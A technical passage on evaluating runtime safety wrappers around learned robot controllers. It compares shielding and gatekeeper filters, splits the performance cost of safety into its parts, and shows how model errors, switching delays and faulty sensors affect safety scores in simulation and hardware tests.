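The scalar machine shows how much difference this can make. Suppose it is at 2.5 and the learned controller pushes back with −0.5 at every step, so the next states are 2.25 and 1.975. Shielding rejects the first action because the fallback, which pushes by only −0.2, cannot recover from 2.25. It switches to the fallback, and the machine eventually hits its stop. Gatekeeper finds that the fallback could take over after two steps, so it lets the learned controller continue. For this controller, the filter-inactive set extends to |x| < 2.27 with shielding, to |x| < 2.52 with a two-step search, and all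 the way to the stop at 3 with a five-step search.

The extra freedom depends on predicting the learned controller correctly. If the controller departed from the prediction at 2.25, the fallback could not keep the machine within its limits. Strict safety would also count 2.5 and 2.25 as violations, because both lie outside R. For a wrapper like gatekeeper, the evaluator should therefore also report how often the machine breaks an actual limit.

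Kim and colleagues tested the filters with a hand-designed main controller in two simulations. In the first, a robot had to cross a narrow hallway while an obstacle repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback moved the robot back to a pocket in the wall. In the second, a car drove along a five-lane road, and the fallback made it change lanes. The table shows the share of steps on which each filter left the main controller's action unchanged, averaged over five trials.

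| Filter | Hallway | Robot reached the goal | Road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the two less permissive filters kept sending the robot back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. Gatekeeper held the robot there for the obstacle's first pass and then let it leave. On the road, all three cars finished, but the other two filters forced a lane change even though the car's own lane was clear. There were only five trials, but the robot and the fallback were the same throughout, so the filters account for the difference.

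Gatekeeper needs more computing time than shielding when it checks switching times one after another. In the hallway, it took 10.9 milliseconds per decision, compared with 1.3 for shielding. Checking the switching times in parallel cut gatekeeper's time to 1.3 milliseconds as well. With a short search horizon or widely spaced switching times, gatekeeper behaves almost like shielding.

Miller and colleagues note that switching at the edge of the recoverable set is safe but can rule out safe uses of the main controller. They instead train the switching rule with reinforcement learning, changing the reward so that unsafe runs score badly. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, the main controller ran significantly more often than with existing switching rules. The method's guarantee applies to the optimal rule, but reinforcement learning may find only an approximation.

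### Dividing up the cost

For the scalar machine, we can divide the performance lost to safety exactly into its parts. Suppose the machine's output at each step equals its state, so a machine held at 3 produces 3 units per step. The learned controller can push by 0.5, which is enough to hold any state up to 5.

| Restriction added | Highest output | Loss | Source of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | – | – |
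| Hard stop at 3 | 3 | 2 | the task |
| Staying in R, with \|x\| < 2 | just under 2 | 1 | a small R |
| Trigger that trips at 1.36 | 1.36 | 0.64 | a poor trigger |

The trip point of 1.36 applies to a monitor that checks only the current state. A one-step look-ahead with an accurate model removes the loss from this trip point, because it predicts that a controller holding the machine at 1.9 will not leave R. A fallback that could push by 0.3 would recover from every state below 3 and remove the loss from a small R. Only the loss from the hard stop would remain.

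On a real machine, nobody knows the highest possible outputs, but an evaluator can estimate each part of the performance loss by changing one thing at a time. Changing only the fallback, then retraining, measures the loss from a small R. Changing only the trigger measures the loss from the trigger. Relaxing the limit in simulation measures the loss from the task. Any remaining loss may come from imperfect training.

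In the quadrotor experiment, a better fallback reduced the error by 0.75 metres, while the ceiling accounts for at least 0.19 metres. In the hallway, a better trigger let the robot finish its task. In both cases, much of the performance loss that seemed due to safety came from the wrapper's design, and engineers could reduce it without accepting more violations.

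## Checking the scores on real hardware, with model errors and with attacks

In a simulation, the wrapper's model can match the machine exactly, because the evaluator writes both. A real machine may be heavier or lighter than modeled, its switch takes time to act, and its sensors can be noisy or wrong. Any of these can make the score worse on hardware than in simulation, and each shows up differently in the log.

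### Four faults on the scalar machine

The earlier learned controller, which pushes the state towards zero by at most 0.15, recovers from anywhere below 1.5. If the machine's real growth factor is 1.12 instead of 1.1, that limit drops to 1.25, and a machine that starts at 1.3 drifts outward. A look-ahead wrapper that still uses 1.1 approves every action, so it never intervenes. The state passes 1.67, the limit of what the fallback can recover from, at step 19 and leaves R at step 24.

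All the scores are perfect until then, but the model error appears in the log from the first step, where the wrapper predicts a next state of 1.28 and the machine goes to 1.306. If the wrapper rejected every action with a predicted state above 1.4, the fallback would take over in time. The intervention rate would rise, and strict safety would stay at 100%.

A late switch to the fallback harms strict safety first. If the switch takes effect one step late, a push of +0.5 that the wrapper rejects at 1.5 still reaches the motor and carries the state out of R. To allow for this, the wrapper must predict two steps ahead, so it intervenes earlier. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) likewise requires enough lead time to cover sensing and switching delays.

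Sensor noise mainly causes unnecessary interventions. If the sensor can be off by up to 0.1, the predicted state can be off by up to 0.11, so the wrapper should approve only predictions below 1.89. A controller that holds the machine at 1.85 then triggers the fallback whenever the sensor reads about 0.04 too high.

A false measurement may not change any score. If a sensor reads 20% low when a machine is at 2.2, the monitor receives 1.76 and the log records the same value.

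| Fault | What usually changes first | Trace in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong mass or friction | Intervention rate, or strict safety if R has no margin | Recorded states differ consistently from predicted ones |
| Late switch | Strict safety | The state leaves R between the alarm and the fallback's first action |
| Noisy sensor | Intervention rate | Many fail-safe intervals of one or two steps |
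| False measurement | No score from the wrapper's own log | A second sensor disagrees with the first |

### A pendulum lighter than its model

*Learning When to Act* measures the effect of a wrong mass in simulation by changing the machine's mass but not the wrapper's model, fallback or thresholds. The table gives the share of steps on which the wrapper overrode the learned controller, averaged over 100 episodes.

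| Real mass relative to the model | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Planar quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30.5% | 13.9% | 0.15% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0.17% |
| 1.3 | 5.0% | 0.8% | 0.14% |

The lighter pendulum swings faster than the model predicts, but it stayed stable in all 100 episodes. An evaluator who counted only stable runs would therefore have seen no change.

The 30.5% override rate has a standard deviation of 24.8 points. According to the paper, the wrapper rarely intervened when the pendulum started near upright but kept intervening when it started further away. An evaluator should therefore also report the rate by starting angle. The rate is higher than the share of time spent under the fallback, because each override shortens the step to 0.05 seconds. The average step was 0.246 seconds, so the fallback was in control for roughly 6% of the time.

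The paper relates these results to each machine's safety margin, the gap between the wrapper's trip angle and the angle at which the fallback reaches its maximum output. The gap is 1.9 degrees for the pendulum and 9.0 degrees for the quadrotor. A wide gap does not by itself explain why the fallback takes over less often, because widening the gap by lowering the trip angle would cause more interventions. The quadrotor may operate further from its trip angle. In addition, its trigger monitors tilt, whereas a change in mass mostly affects altitude if the rotational inertia stays the same.

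Training with a mass drawn at random from 0.6 to 1.4 times the nominal value in each episode cut the worst rate, that of the light pendulum, from 30.5% to zero. The rate for the heavy pendulum was 6.4%, no better than before, and the rate for the quadrotor rose to about 1% at every mass.

The paper also reports tests with steady forces, probably on these retrained controllers, since the results without force match theirs. A torque of a quarter of the pendulum motor's maximum raised the override rate to 88.5%. Every episode still finished safely, although the unassisted safe fraction was at most 11.5%.

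An ablation removed the wrapper and its penalty from both training and testing. The average time between the learned controllers' updates then fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on the pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on the cart-pole, and the cart strayed further from its target. The paper concludes that the wrapper is essential. For the pendulum, the benefit probably came from training, because the wrapper never intervened at nominal mass in the mass tests. The ablation doesn't include the lighter pendulum, so it can't show how many of those 100 episodes would have failed without the wrapper.

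A low override rate can also leave the fallback untested. On a more detailed quadrotor model with 12 state variables, the wrapper never intervened at any of the three masses, so the runs with the learned controller never used the fallback. The paper's stability proof does not cover the fallback for this quadrotor, and in the linear model some deviations grow by 19% per update under it.

### Model error on a real humanoid

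In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) put an optimisation-based filter around a walking controller for the Unitree H1 humanoid robot. The robot's real mass differed from the official model by more than 8 kilograms, over 10% of its weight. They corrected the model as well as they could, then ran the controller with and without the filter for about a minute each, in simulation and on the robot.

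| Violations per second | Simulation, filter off / on | Robot, filter off / on |
|---|---|---|
| Motor torque | 3.14 / 0 | 8.97 / 0 |
| Joint speed | 0 / 0 | 1.05 / 0.80 |
| Joint position | 0 / 0 | 0.02 / 0 |
| Total | 3.14 / 0 | 10.04 / 0.80 |

The filter cut total violations on the robot by 92%, but almost all of the reduction was in torque violations. The filter sets the torque command, so it can keep it within limits even with a poor model, but joint speed depends on how the robot responds. Speed violations fell by only a quarter, which could be chance in such a short test, and a second version of the filter had more of them (1.32 per second) than no filter.

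Muraccioli and colleagues also derive how far the speed can exceed its limit. Let h be the distance below the limit, δ the largest error in the predicted acceleration, and λ a setting for how sharply the filter restricts acceleration near the limit. Then

h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−λt) − (δ/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)).

The first term fades with time, so a joint that starts within its limit can exceed it by at most δ/λ. For example, with an acceleration error of up to 2 radians per second squared and λ = 10 per second, the excess is at most 0.2 radians per second. The bound holds only while the filter can find a permitted action. An evaluator can compare the bound with the largest excess in the log. If the recorded excess is larger and the filter always found a permitted action, the model error was larger than assumed.

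### One robot in three stages

Jäger and colleagues tested their path-following robot first in a simulation that used the same equations as R, then in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, and finally on hardware. The 1-metre limit applied in all three stages. In the first stage, the injected fault reversed the steering for three seconds.

The wrapper has two fallbacks, both versions of the same path-following rule. One drives at 1 metre per second and can recover from more states, while the other drives at 1.5 metres per second and usually recovers sooner. The main controller may continue if either fallback could recover from the predicted state, so its operating region is the union of their regions. During a recovery, the wrapper switches to the faster fallback once the robot is inside that fallback's region.

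These are the first-stage results, from 1,000 runs per row:

| Fallback | Mean distance from path at takeover | Mean recovery time | Largest distance in any run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower one | 0.406 m | 2.82 s | 0.982 m |
| Faster one | 0.392 m | 2.34 s | 0.964 m |
| Both | 0.439 m | 2.46 s | 0.967 m |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison because the main controller drove at 1.5 metres per second in both. Adding the slower fallback let the main controller stray 12% further before the wrapper intervened.

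The regions also depend on how sharply the path bends, so Jäger and colleagues calculated one for each narrow range of curvature. The wrapper uses only those that apply to the stretch ahead, whose curvature it estimates from nearby points on the path. A short window of points is sensitive to noise and causes false interventions, but with a long window the wrapper can underestimate a sharp bend and miss a danger. Jäger and colleagues used the short window in the first stage and the long one afterwards, which makes the intervention rates harder to compare across stages.

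Predicting one control period ahead was enough in the first stage, but in the worst run the robot came within 1.8 centimetres of the limit. At 1 metre per second, it travels 5 centimetres in one 50-millisecond period. In the equations, a new command also takes effect immediately, whereas on a real robot the wheels slip, the motors respond late and acceleration is limited. Jäger and colleagues say a better calculation of R should include all three effects. Until it does, a longer prediction has to make up for them.

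| Prediction horizon | Largest distance, first simulation | Largest distance, realistic simulation | Largest distance, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 5 periods | – | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 10 periods | – | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 15 periods | – | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The realistic simulation correctly showed that five periods were too few, but it also suggested that ten would be enough, which was not true on the real robot. The simulated runs used one gentle circle and one fallback at a time, but even a separate simulated test with both fallbacks and a winding path stayed within 0.89 metres at ten periods.

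None of the 70 interventions with a horizon of fifteen periods led to a violation. Even if they were independent, this would only show, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 4.2% per intervention. The same tests were used to choose the horizon, so new runs are needed to confirm it. For the three runs with a neural network, Jäger and colleagues used a horizon of twelve periods. The robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path outside the sections they excluded.

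Computing time explains little of the need for a long horizon. The wrapper had 50 milliseconds for each decision. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, it took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at most, almost 150 times the average. A later decision could take longer than any in the test, and Jäger and colleagues call for a formal timing analysis.

### The Furuta pendulum and the rover

The Furuta pendulum of Nesti and colleagues allows much less time, with a control period of only 4 milliseconds. They chose the matrix P to make the ellipsoid xᵀPx < 1 as large as possible and use xᵀPx as an instability index. The fallback takes over when the index reaches 1 and returns control once it falls below 0.1.

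The ellipsoid was checked in simulation by sampling its boundary while varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback did not fail from any sampled state. A 5% variation may be too small for some machines, given that the humanoid's mass was off by more than 10%.

The learned controller is a small neural network trained in a simulation that included random pushes. On the real pendulum, the fault was a strong push. In the plotted run, the network drove the pendulum towards instability after the push. The fallback then took over, brought the index down, and returned control to the network.

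The monitor also checks that the network's output is fresh, so the fallback can take over when the network is late. Sending the state to the network and getting an action back took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds over 10,000 samples. Each period lasts 4 milliseconds, so the slowest exchange finished about 0.02 milliseconds before the period ended. 10,000 periods last 40 seconds, which is too short to rule out occasional late outputs. If the log records why each fail-safe interval began, an evaluator can distinguish late outputs from departures from R.

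As with any exit trigger, excluded safety is 100% if the monitor and the score use the same measurements, so strict safety is more useful here. An evaluator can calculate strict safety, the unassisted safe fraction and the intervention rate from a log of the index and the active controller. The log should also record the time of each push. Otherwise, an evaluator who attributes each exit to the controller that acted last would wrongly count exits caused by a push against the network. Nesti and colleagues plot one recovery and give no totals over repeated pushes, so their experiment shows that the mechanism works but not how often it fails.

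The second machine is a rover about the size of a small cart, which drives down a 20-metre corridor with two turns. It uses a lidar (a laser distance sensor) to define three zones around obstacles, instead of a region of attraction. The wrapper limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outermost zone and 1 metre per second in the middle one. In the innermost zone it stops the rover, and a person has to approve the restart.

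| Fault or test | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Constant command near the top speed of 3 m/s, towards a wall | The rover slowed down and stopped without a collision |
| Cardboard box thrown in front of the moving rover | The wrapper triggered a stop within 100 ms |
| Network's speed commands doubled, to as much as 2 m/s | The rover weaved and the wrapper limited its speed, but it finished without a safety stop |

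The lidar updates every 100 milliseconds, and at top speed the rover covers 30 centimetres in that time. The zones have to allow for this as well as the braking distance.

Strict safety in the sense used so far requires an R. Without one, an evaluator can report collisions, safety stops and the share of steps on which the wrapper lowered the speed. Time spent in a zone would be a poor substitute because the network normally commands at most 1 metre per second, so the limits in the two outer zones do not change its commands.

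### An independent record of the state

In the 2026 journal version of their paper, Nesti and colleagues discuss two lidar errors. A false reading close to the rover causes an unnecessary stop. A reading that places an obstacle too far away is more dangerous, because the wrapper may not stop the rover in time. They recorded neither error in their experiments but recommend a separate module to detect sensor faults.

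A monitor can miss a departure from R if a fault or an attack corrupts its measurements. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) states that when a wrapper has only partial information about the state, its guarantee requires a design that accounts for measurement errors. The paper also proves a limit on what any such design can achieve.

Nesti and colleagues run the network in a separate virtual machine, which protects the monitor from faults and attacks on the network's side. But on the rover, the network and the monitor both use distances from the same lidar. If those distances are wrong, a score calculated from them is wrong too.

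The evaluator therefore needs a record from a different sensor that the wrapper does not use, such as a camera system above the rover's course. Suppose a wrapper with an exit trigger runs for 1,000 steps, and the fallback acts exactly when the wrapper's own measurement is outside R:

| Wrapper's measurement | Independent record in R | Independent record outside R |
|---|---|---|
| In R | 940 steps | 30 steps |
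| Outside R | 10 steps | 20 steps |

Computed from the wrapper's own log, strict safety is 97% and excluded safety is 100%. Computed from the independent record, strict safety is 95% and excluded safety is 96.9%, because 30 of the 970 steps under the learned controller were outside R. Excluded safety is 100% by design when computed from the log, but with the independent record it measures how often the monitor missed a departure from R.

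The two records need synchronised clocks, because at 3 metres per second a clock error of 100 milliseconds would misplace the rover by 30 centimetres. The second sensor also has to be fast enough for the machine. The pendulum's R depends on angular velocities as well as angles, and a camera at 30 frames per second would take only one picture for every eight control periods.

The independent sensor also has errors, so the evaluator should calculate a lower and an upper limit for each score. If the sensor on the scalar machine can be wrong by up to 0.05, counting only steps with a reading below 1.95 gives the lower limit for strict safety, and counting all steps with a reading below 2.05 gives the upper limit.
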